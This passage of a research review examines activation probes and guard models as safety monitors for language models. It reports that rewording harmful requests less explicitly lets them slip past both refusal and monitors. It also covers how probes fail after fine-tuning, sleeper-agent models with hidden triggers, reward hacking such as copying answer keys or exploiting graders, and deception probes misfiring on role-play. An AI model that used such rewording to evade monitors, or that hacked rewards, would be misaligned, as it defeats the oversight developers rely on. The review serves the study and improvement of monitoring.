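Suppose both scores depend only on the text and rank A's refused prompts above B's 70% of the time. The AUROC is then 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the statistic is 0. If each score instead follows its own model's decisions, with AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.7, the statistic is 0.5. For comparison, the statistic was 0.45 to 0.49 for a score that measures only the model's plan to refuse, calculated as its probability of opening the reply with a typical refusal word.

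The tests covered 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Latent Guard compares a request's activations with the averages of harmful and harmless examples. The statistic for its link to the model's refusal decision was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the last token before the reply. At that later token, activations in the first 40% of layers were as independent of the decision as those at the end of the request, and the link appeared only in later layers.

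This supports the separation by position that Zhao and colleagues reported. But as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, any part of the plan that all the models share cancels out in the test, so a score of zero does not prove that refusal plays no role.

The link between recognising harm and refusing may also vary between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models and finds that refusal depends on harm in two and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth is unclear. The evidence for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, one of the two models where refusal depends on harm, is only a correlation. The cosine similarity between GPT-OSS's harmfulness and refusal directions was 0.16, close to the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues measured in Llama 2.

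### Equal numbers of false alarms

Lowering a probe's threshold catches more harmful prompts but also causes more false alarms, so a fair comparison with refusal has to hold false alarms equal. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. They then counted how many harmful prompts each caught.

The test was deliberately hard. It had 1,712 harmful requests, reworded with slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks, and 536 harmless ones that contained alarming words or were wrapped in a jailbreak. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts (about 24) and 32.1% of the harmful ones.

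| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 31.5% |
| Word-counting classifier | 23.9% |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |

When applied at the end of the request, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did in 13 of the 15 models, and it didn't catch more in any of them. The word-counting classifier ranked the prompts better than Latent Guard in every model, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with Latent Guard's median of 0.62 across the models. The classifier was trained on 2,000 examples of each class and Latent Guard on 100, but training Latent Guard on the larger set raised its AUROC only to 0.65.

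The linear probe benefited more from the larger set, reaching an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier trained on the same examples did nearly as well using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small separate model computes to summarise a text. So for most of this test, the monitored model's activations added little to what a much smaller model could provide. The exception was requests with persuasive arguments, where the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's.

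These results weaken the hope behind Latent Guard that the harmfulness signal remains when a jailbreak gets the model to answer. Mishra and colleagues reproduced the encouraging result when they chose the threshold using ordinary harmless prompts. The linear probe then flagged 79% of the jailbreak prompts that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, while the models refused 4.5% of those prompts. The signal was therefore also present in harmless requests worded like the jailbreaks.

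### Where the extra catches come from

Moving Latent Guard to the last token before the reply makes it catch more harmful prompts than the model's own refusals do, with a median of 43.9% compared with 32.1%. The median gain within a single model was smaller, at 7 percentage points, because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. Latent Guard was clearly better than refusal in twelve models and clearly worse in none.

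A monitor can beat refusal only by flagging harmful prompts that the model answered. With r for the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses,

gain = (1 − r) × recall on answered prompts − r × share of refused prompts missed

At the median values, the model refused 32% of prompts, and the probe flagged 18% of the answered prompts and missed 6% of the refused ones. The share of prompts the probe flagged was therefore about 10 percentage points higher than the share the model refused (0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06).

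Much of that gain may come from errors in the labels. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as an answer if it contained no stock refusal phrases. Another language model checked 135 such replies to harmful prompts and classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in unusual words. A probe that flags those prompts has detected a refusal that the phrase search missed. Some of the gain is probably real, though. The researchers read the openings of 12 replies to prompts the probe had flagged, and three or four complied outright.

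With more labelled examples of harm, a linear probe applied just before the reply lost its advantage over the model's own refusals. Its gain fell from 8 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 points with 2,000, and its disagreement statistic fell from 0.25 to 0.12. If the advantage had come from judging harm, the additional examples should have increased it. Training on harm had weakened the probe's connection to the refusal decision, and it caught fewer harmful prompts as a result.

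The same pattern held across all 38 readers tested, each a combination of scoring method, training set and read position. Every reader with a disagreement statistic of 0.25 or more beat refusal, by 4 to 10 points. No reader fell between 0.18 and 0.25, and those at 0.18 or below had a median gain of at most 3 points. The readers that beat refusal appear to measure the same decision more finely, since they give a high score to a near-refusal that a yes-or-no count would miss.

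The one exception was a faithful linear probe at the end of the request, which beat refusal by 47 points when the researchers set the threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words. The probe had learned to discount alarming words, but at that threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak wrappers.

The missed prompts may still be detectable. Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate when given a written definition of harm. It flagged 52% of the harmful prompts that the models had answered, from the text alone. However, it needs a separate call for every prompt, so it costs more than a probe.

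Mishra and colleagues tested only two read positions and fairly simple probes. An attention probe that combines evidence from the whole request might do better. The study's thresholds also depend on about 24 harmless prompts per model, so the figures for individual models are uncertain.

### Recall on the requests that a model answers

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, included an attention probe and directly compared refused and answered requests. The study used 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks, each written at three levels of explicitness (how openly the wording states its aim). Language models wrote most of the versions and checked that the underlying request stayed the same. Two people reviewed a sample and agreed in at least 97% of cases.

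The main model was Google's Gemma 4 31B. Karne sampled eight replies to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 12 requests (1.9%) at the most explicit level, 71 (11%) at the middle level and 340 (53%) at the least explicit. Karne then set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chats. The table shows results for the least explicit level, first for three monitors that read activations and then for four guard models.

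| Monitor | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

The problem is hard to see from the AUROC, which was above 0.9 for both probes at this level. At the most explicit level, the linear probe flagged 94% of all requests, nearly all of them requests that Gemma refused every time.

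Still, the linear probe flagged about 71 of the 340 answered requests, and refusal alone would not have reliably stopped any of them. Whether that is worth the false alarms depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a million chats include 100 harmful requests, all at the least explicit level, where Gemma answers most often. Gemma would answer about 53 of them, and the probe would flag 11 of those 53, but it would also flag 10,000 harmless chats. That is about 900 false alarms for each harmful answer prevented.

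The ratio also depends on which harmless chats are used to set the threshold. Karne repeated the test with a different public collection of conversations, where the original thresholds flagged 2% to 3.6% of harmless prompts. After Karne adjusted the thresholds to flag 1% of those prompts, the ratio rose to 8.1 for the linear probe and 11.3 for the attention probe.

### Explicit wording as a sign of harm

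Refused and answered requests differ in more than wording, so the gap could arise because the answered ones are milder. Karne tested this by comparing the same requests at different levels of explicitness. Of the 647 requests, 344 received only refusals at the most explicit level but at least one answer at a less explicit level. For 86% of these 344, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful when measured against the original request.

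For each request, Karne also measured how far Gemma's activations lay along the harmfulness direction, in standard deviations of the readings for harmless chats. Refused requests averaged 3.1 at the least explicit level and 4.9 at the most explicit. Answered requests stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 at every level. The threshold for flagging 1% of harmless chats was 2.1, between the two groups. For the 344 requests above, the reading was on average 3.8 lower for the version that Gemma answered than for the most explicit version.

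This complicates the distinction between judgment and plan. A probe may reflect the request rather than the model's decision and still miss the requests that the model answers. This is because less explicit wording weakens both the model's judgment of harm and its tendency to refuse. Mishra and colleagues accept this explanation for probes at the end of the request. They argue that a probe just before the reply misses the same requests because it reads the decision itself.

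Guard models have the same weakness, even though they don't use the monitored model's activations. Karne took the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations between the least and most explicit versions and added it as the guard processed less explicit requests. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text had not changed. A change calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%, and a random change of the same size had no effect. Explicit wording was therefore enough to make this guard flag a request, whether or not the request was harmful.

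Combining monitors does not help much when they miss the same requests. No pair of monitors outperformed the best single monitor when the pair flagged every request that either one flagged and its combined false-alarm rate was limited to 1%.

### Retraining a guard on all three levels

If a guard model makes errors because it relies on how explicit a request is, training it on harmful requests at every level of explicitness should help. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the others, resetting the threshold each time so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless chats. The last column below shows results on XSTest prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless.

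| Training examples | Answered requests flagged | Less explicit harmless requests flagged | XSTest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

When trained on only harmful requests at three levels of indirectness, the guard learned to flag indirect wording itself. Adding harmless requests at the same levels removed most of those false alarms and left recall at 0.89 on harmful requests that the model answered, up from 0.24. The guard still flagged about 23 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, up from one.

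Lowering the original guard's threshold would have worked less well than retraining it. With the threshold low enough to reach a recall of 0.68, the original guard flagged 10% of ordinary chats and 11.2% of XSTest. The retrained guard had higher recall and a tenth as many false alarms on ordinary chats.

Adding harmless requests that contain alarming words, along with a penalty for changing the guard's original scores on harmless text, reduced the XSTest rate to 4.8%. Recall on answered requests barely changed, at 88%, but average recall on requests with persuasive arguments fell from 36% to 23%.

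The wrong harmless examples can also make a guard worse. Karne took the training set whose harmful requests kept their original wording and added 1,350 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that models tend to refuse needlessly. Recall on answered requests fell from 42% to 4%. The OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect, so the guard apparently learned that indirect requests are safe. Schwarz's results showed that training on harmless requests about dangerous subjects helps, and Karne's result adds the condition that each style of wording has to appear among both the harmful and the harmless examples.

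Karne retrained guard models but not probes. The same method might work for probes too, since training on 2,000 varied examples made Mishra and colleagues' linear probe much more robust to persuasive arguments. But nobody has shown that it closes this gap.

### How much the original activations add

One reason a probe might outperform a text classifier is that it reads the same computations that produce the model's behaviour. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. It studied behaviour other than harmful replies, so its result is only indirect evidence about harmfulness probes.

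In the main task, a model reads a personal anecdote with a hint from the user and judges whether the writer was in the wrong. The monitor is a small set of extra weights that switches on after the conversation ends. It uses the stored activations and outputs yes or no to whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

The researchers trained one monitor on activations from the original conversation and others on activations from altered copies run through the same model. Every monitor predicted what happened in the original. One copy added a system prompt, another put the whole exchange in a single message, and a third paraphrased the anecdote. The researchers also tested a score based on how strongly the model favored its chosen answer over the alternative. The table gives the AUROCs.

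| Source of the prediction | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Extra system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Preference for the chosen answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original activations did best throughout, but they beat the best altered copy by at most 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, the difference could be due to chance. The original activations also had a small advantage on a second task, in which an agent reviews code that comes with a planted instruction to accept it.

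The advantage was often larger when paraphrasing the anecdote changed the model's behavior. In those cases, the simple preference score was much less reliable, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than in other cases. This makes sense because when a decision depends on exact wording, only the original run contains the computation that produced it.

These results suggest that an operator could run a second instance of the model over a transcript and lose little accuracy. The main advantage of reading the original activations is then that the model has already computed them. The results don't show that a text classifier would do as well, because even the altered copies went through the monitored model.

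### A cheap first stage or a record of attempts

One reply to these studies, also based on how little computation probes need, is that a probe need not beat refusal if it only selects requests for a better monitor to examine. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little computation to reject most of the negative examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe combined with a language model did better than either alone, except when they used the language model that needed the most computation.

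The reply works only if the first stage passes on the requests that matter, since the second stage never sees the rest. Karne counted how many of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded less explicitly got past each monitor. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless chats, the attention probe missed 259 of them (75%). At 5%, which is close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates, it missed 130 (38%), and at 10% it missed 93 (27%). A looser threshold therefore makes a probe much more useful as a first stage, and the second stage can clear most of the extra false alarms, but even at 10% more than a quarter of these requests would never reach the second stage.

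Flags on refused requests can also help a company find users who keep trying. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes a system that classifies requests by risk and warns organisations whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that can stop a reply partway, alongside automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

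The imbalance that Karne found matters less for this purpose. Suppose a user makes ten harmful requests at the least explicit level, and the model refuses nine and answers one. At Karne's rates, the linear probe would flag about six of the nine refused requests and have a 21% chance of flagging the answered one. Those flags would be enough to draw attention to the account, but counting refusals would record all nine, so the probe adds little unless refusals are hard to recognise. The phrase search by Mishra and colleagues showed that they sometimes are, and a probe applied just before the reply could help to find refusals worded unusually.

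A record of attempts also accumulates false alarms, mostly for people whose work involves dangerous subjects. Schwarz's improved probes flagged 16% to 26% of harmless requests that shared a subject with a harmful one. At that rate, twenty such requests from a security analyst would produce three to five flags. A user with ordinary interests would get about that many from 300 to 500 requests, assuming a 1% false positive rate. Counting flags therefore does not average out these errors, because they keep happening to the same people.

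The consequences can be harder to reverse than a blocked reply. OpenAI asks developers to attach an identifier to each of their users, and after a high-confidence violation it blocks that identifier from its models. According to its guide, the company cannot currently unblock an identifier. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned 1,700 bans, or roughly 3%. Those figures cover bans for every reason and only the users who appealed, so they do not measure how often a monitor's false alarms cause someone to lose an account.

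## Using probes for early warning and to test safety training

Probes might give earlier warning of a harmful reply, even where using them as filters adds little to the model's own refusals. They can also help developers find out why a model answered a harmful request, but a false alarm may lead developers to fix the wrong problem.

### Predicting an unsafe answer from partial reasoning

In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to pursue a dangerous hidden goal when a trigger appeared. The researchers built the probes from generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired with the answers "yes" and "no". The probes predicted when the models would switch to the hidden behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. Behaviour that developers have trained a model to show in response to a sharp trigger may be much easier to predict than ordinary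 misbehaviour.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a probe more time to warn of an unsafe answer. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Training on maths and science had weakened these models' refusals, so they often complied. The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence and made the model answer from that point. An automated grader classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The probe was a logistic regression on the end-of-sentence activation compressed to 50 numbers.

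They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 scores as percentages for one seven-billion-parameter model on three public datasets of harmful requests. Every monitor could use the whole chain of thought.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
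| ModernBERT, a small text classifier | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| The collection's own harm classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

On a sample of 60 cases, the probe also beat the larger GPT-4.1 and seven computer science students. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they relied on irrelevant clues such as the length of the chain.

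The text of a chain of thought is a poor guide to whether the model will comply, because the model can discuss the harm at length before refusing, or object to the request before complying. In one case the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the harmful instructions.

Chan and colleagues then tested how early the probe could predict the answer, using chains of up to 4,000 tokens. After 30 to 40 sentences, F1 was about 50 to 60 for answers that came 50 sentences later, compared with 35 to 40 after five sentences or fewer. Probes trained on complete chains made these early predictions better than probes trained to look ahead, which suggests that the outcome is often determined early. In a related test, F1 was already about 50 before any reasoning, so some of the signal comes from the request itself, and it rose steadily to between 75 and 80 at the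 end. The researchers estimate that a reliable prediction needs about half the chain.

These scores do not directly give a false alarm rate, because Chan and colleagues treat safe answers as the positive class. Suppose 270 of 1,000 answers are safe, about the share in StrongReject, and the probe's precision and recall are both 69%. It then correctly predicts 186 of the safe answers and wrongly warns about the other 84, a false alarm rate of 31%. It also misses 84 of the 730 unsafe answers. Cutting off a model that was about to refuse does little harm, but every request in the study was harmful, so the results do not show how often the probe would interrupt a harmless conversation.

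Monitoring models by reading their text may also become harder. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as a reason to develop monitors that read activations during both training and deployment. Chan and colleagues used their probe on small models that did write out their reasoning, so their results are only weak evidence of how well such monitors would work on a model that doesn't.

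### Recognising harm and refusing it

When a model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it but failed to refuse. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that these failures need different remedies and can't be told apart from the model's output alone. A probe at the end of the request could in principle distinguish them, because harmfulness and refusal are at least partly separate in the activations.

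| Harm recognised inside? | Request refused? | Diagnosis | Effect of the probe's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safety training works as intended | Count too high, because it includes needless refusals |
| Yes | No | Failure of refusal | Count too high, because it includes harm the model never recognised |
| No | No | Failure of recognition, if the request is harmful | Count too low |
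| No | Yes | Over-refusal, if the request is harmless | Count too low |

A false alarm here is when the probe flags a request as harmful but the model itself does not represent it as harmful. False alarms make some needless refusals look justified. They also make it look as if the model recognized harm but failed to refuse, when it failed to recognize the harm. A developer might then train the model to refuse more firmly when it needs more examples of disguised harm. If the probe raises a false alarm on a harmless request that the model rightly answered, the developer might even train the model to refuse such requests.

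Suppose a model answers 100 harmful requests, having recognised the harm in 60 of them. A probe that flags 90% of recognised cases and 70% of unrecognised ones flags 54 + 28 = 82, so failures of refusal appear to make up 82% of the total. If the developer knew both rates, the true share would follow from

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

which gives (0.82 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.6. But dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error in the measured share by five. The larger difficulty is that there is no independent label for what a model recognises internally, so neither rate can be measured directly.

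The diagnosis also depends on the threshold. With a strict threshold, Karne's attention probe missed most of the requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded less explicitly, but with a looser one it flagged most of them. A developer using the strict threshold would conclude that Gemma mostly fails to recognise these requests, while one using the looser threshold would conclude that it mostly recognises them but doesn't refuse.

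### Harm signals in models that no longer refuse

Llorente-Saguer tested whether the harm signal depends on refusal training, using three versions of each of four small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters). The base version had learned only to predict text. The chat version had also learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The third was an "abliterated" copy of the chat version, with its weights edited so that the model can no longer use a direction that controls refusal.

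The probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost equally well in all three versions. The average AUROC was 0.982, and the abliterated copies differed from the chat versions by at most 0.003. An abliterated model therefore seems to be a clear case of refusal failing while the harm signal remains.

That conclusion depends on what the signal represents. Llorente-Saguer trained the probes on 100 requests from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca. In the original files, AdvBench requests all end with a full stop and Alpaca instructions almost never do. Final punctuation alone separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99 before Llorente-Saguer removed it. The requests still differed in subject, and Schwarz's word-counting classifiers had scored almost perfectly after training on the same two collections. A model would still have information about a request's subject after refusal was removed, and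 so would a base model. The results show that a probe can find such a signal without refusal training, but they don't show that the signal represents harmfulness.

Even on these fairly easy requests, the best probe had an average recall of about 80% at a 1% false positive rate. The diagnostic table would count the roughly 20% of harmful requests that the probe missed as cases where the model did not detect harm.

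Llorente-Saguer also compared two ways of reading the activations in the four chat models. One took the highest value of each entry across the request's tokens, and the other read only the last template token before the reply. Both gave an AUROC of about 0.99, but their directions were 73° apart on average. Removing the last-token direction from the activations and training new probes lowered the AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 for probes that read the last token, but changed it by at most 0.02 for probes that used the highest values.

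Two researchers could therefore examine the same edited activations and reach opposite conclusions about whether the harm signal survived. Llorente-Saguer's main result, that the signal survives the removal of refusal, comes from readings across the request's tokens. It does not show that the signal also survives at the last template token, where abliteration finds the direction it removes.

Training can also rotate the direction. In three of the four model families, a probe trained on the base version worked almost as well on the chat version. In Gemma 3, the direction moved by 73°, and the old probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for a new one. A developer who kept the old probe could wrongly conclude that chat training had destroyed Gemma's ability to recognise harm.

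### Frozen probes after model updates

Companies update their models regularly, so this problem affects live monitors as well as experiments. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after 12 kinds of model update. The four kinds of probe were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests a model should refuse. Across six layers and five training samples, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

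Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of additional weights. Developers can keep these weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
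|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate weights | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The last two columns give the share of comparisons. Quantisation was mostly harmless, but fine-tuning badly weakened nearly half the probes. Results were almost identical whether the developer served the weights separately or merged, which indicates that the fine-tuning itself caused the damage.

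Large drops were also more common for some probe targets than others. Across all updates, they affected 57% of comparisons for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests the model should refuse. The probe for requests the model should refuse stayed comparatively stable even when the update was safety training, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe associated with it. In a smaller check, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read replies and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts.

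A small fall in AUROC can again hide a larger practical loss. For the harmfulness probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, while the median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by ten percentage points. The recall figure assumes that the threshold still gives a 1% false positive rate after the update, which may not hold. For example, if harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold 2.33 above their mean gives a 1% false positive rate. An update that raises every harmful and harmless score by 1 leaves the AUROC unchanged but raises the false positive rate to about 9% at the same threshold.

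The information itself usually survives. In 42 cases that Duan checked, new probes trained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. That requires labelled data, but Duan also found a repair that doesn't. A developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that converts the new activations h′ into approximations of the old ones. The frozen probe then computes

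score = σ(w · (A h′) + b)

Of 216 cases in a targeted test, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired them all. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the loss or brought the AUROC above 0.70, which is a generous standard. But the harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951, and the personal-information probes recovered almost completely.

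The repair needs access to the old model, some computation on both models, and a separate matrix for each layer. The developer must still set a new threshold on labelled harmless examples, because a recovered AUROC does not guarantee the old false positive rate. Duan tested only two models, with two and seven billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. Rechecking every probe after fine-tuning is safest. If that would take too long, Duan's method of predicting which probes will fail can help the developer decide which to check first.

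### Probes as a training signal

The updates described so far did not use the probe, but a developer can also train a model with one, by penalising activations that the probe scores as harmful. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on models that no longer refused harmful requests or had never learned to. A second penalty kept each model's output close to its original output.

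When the probe stayed frozen during training, its scores stopped tracking the model's behaviour. The activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but most replies remained harmful and a harm signal was still present. Duan's updates had produced a similar mismatch by accident. Someone using the diagnostic table would conclude from the frozen probe's scores that the model no longer recognised harm, when the probe had gone out of date.

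Retraining the probe as the model changed, or replacing it at every step, worked better. The model complied with substantially fewer harmful requests and became somewhat less useful. A newly trained probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations in every layer, so later monitors would have a signal to use.

These models seldom refused outright. They interpreted harmful requests as harmless ones or changed the subject. A search for stock refusal phrases would count such replies as answers, so the table would wrongly show that the models had failed to refuse. This is a more serious version of the labelling problem that Mishra and colleagues found, because here the unusual refusals are the main result of the training.

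Text monitors carry the same risk. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that a monitor that is useful early in training can stop detecting misbehaviour later if developers use its flags as penalties. They instead confine what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This worked in small models with simple monitors. With this method, a false alarm would presumably make the model lose what it had learned from an honest attempt.

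### Watching for cheating

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in training or on a test without doing the task as intended, for example by copying an answer key or exploiting a mistake in the program that grades its work. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks for agents. Its definition is broad and includes copying remembered solutions when the instructions ask the model to solve the problem itself.

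Goodfire's researchers found a direction that accompanies cheating by taking a mean difference between simple, artificial code examples, and built probes to detect it. According to Goodfire, the probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the chain of thought, and work on tasks unlike those in their training data.

To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for ordinary internet texts that activate it strongly. One describes computers designed to do well on a speed test but not in normal use, and another describes a machine-learning system that hid information it would need later. Both texts are about cheating, which supports the link with the concept. But the direction activates even though neither writer is cheating, which is the same problem as with the Claude features for deception and bias. It might also activate when a model notices a flaw in the grader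 and reports it, or considers a shortcut and rejects it. Honest attempts like these are the right ones for measuring the probes' false positive rate.

The best language models that detect reward hacking by reading text reach an AUROC of 0.96 on *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that combines several collections of reward hacking examples. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of honest attempts and Qwen 3.5 Flash flagged 3.5%, but the weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, flagged 35.3%. The test cases differ from Goodfire's, so these figures cannot show whether probes are more accurate than monitors that read text.

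Low precision is less of a problem here than in live traffic, as long as cheating is common. The table assumes 80% recall and uses the lowest and highest of these false positive rates.

| Share of attempts that involve cheating | Precision at 2.2% false positives | Precision at 35.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 69% |
| 1% | 27% | 2% |

If developers reduce cheating enough, most of a monitor's flags will be false alarms by the end, even if most were correct at the start and its recall and false positive rate never change.

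Goodfire proposes using the flags to pause an attempt in progress, or to find broken tasks that encourage cheating so that developers can repair them. Pausing relies on a single flag, so each false alarm interrupts honest work. False alarms matter less when looking for broken tasks, because a developer can compare many attempts. With 80% recall and a 3.5% false positive rate, 100 honest attempts at a sound task produce three or four flags, while 100 attempts at a task where 60 involve cheating produce about 49. But if the task is to write or repair a grading program, the subject might trigger the probe in most honest attempts, and the developer would then spend time trying to repair a sound task.

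## Deception probes tested on sarcasm, recitation and role-play

A language model can write a false sentence without trying to deceive anyone. It may be joking, playing a game, reciting an actor's line or speaking as a character who sincerely believes something untrue. A probe that reacts to any falsehood will raise false alarms in these cases, just as a probe that reacts to any mention of harm will raise them on refusals. Two studies from 2026 tested published deception probes on such texts. Both found serious errors, but they labelled role-play in opposite ways, so the same flag can count as a false alarm in one study and a correct detection in the other.

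### Training on honest and deceptive instructions

Developers often train deception probes on instruction pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Developers take a statement, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and insert it as the model's reply to two different instructions. One instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other tells the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. A logistic regression then learns to predict from the activations which instruction the model received.

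The developers discard the last five tokens of each reply. After "The blue whale is the", the model could still write "largest" or "smallest", so the probe has to rely on how the instruction affected the model rather than on whether the finished statement is true.

The two replies are identical, so any difference in their activations must come from the instructions. Besides changing the model's intent, the deceptive instructions introduce the subject of deception, give the model a disreputable character to play, and make a false ending more likely. All four changes always occur together in training, so the labels don't train the probe to detect intent rather than the other three.

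Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on short scenes in which a character has a reason either to lie or to tell the truth. The replies themselves differ between the two kinds of scene, so the probe can learn to detect lies, but it can also learn to detect the kind of scene in which people lie.

### Sarcasm, games and recited lines

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on human-like failures in AI needs stronger evidence. As a demonstration, they ran both probes on Llama 3.3 70B while it produced text that they considered honest. They labelled the text this way because the model was visibly not trying to fool the user.

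Some prompts were requests for sarcasm, and the model called the Mona Lisa "completely-underappreciated". Others were games of "wrong answers only", and the model described the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. In the recital test, the model played an actor rehearsing a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery. In other tests, it translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, or spoke as an alien or a medieval peasant with limited knowledge. The table shows how much of this text each probe flagged as deceptive.

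| Test | Instruction-pair probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactual, recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Alien, paraphrase, translation | below 36% | below 36% |

The role-play probe had the higher false positive rate in every test. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes cannot distinguish lying from playing a role, and that they react to role-play, false information or text about deception.

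None of these explains all the results. The recital and translation tests both involve repeating someone else's lie, yet the probes flagged at least 87% of recitals and less than 36% of translations. This may be because only the actor speaks as the liar. The content of the replies may also matter, because the probes' scores are averages over all tokens. In the printed examples, the recital contains only the lie, while the translation and the paraphrase end with a comment on the work, which would lower a high average. The probes may have flagged few alien replies partly because some were true, since the alien in the printed example correctly names Russia as the largest country.

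The instruction-pair probe flagged only 4% of the peasant's statements, which included the claim that the human eye can see evil spirits in the dark. The probe therefore doesn't react to every falsehood.

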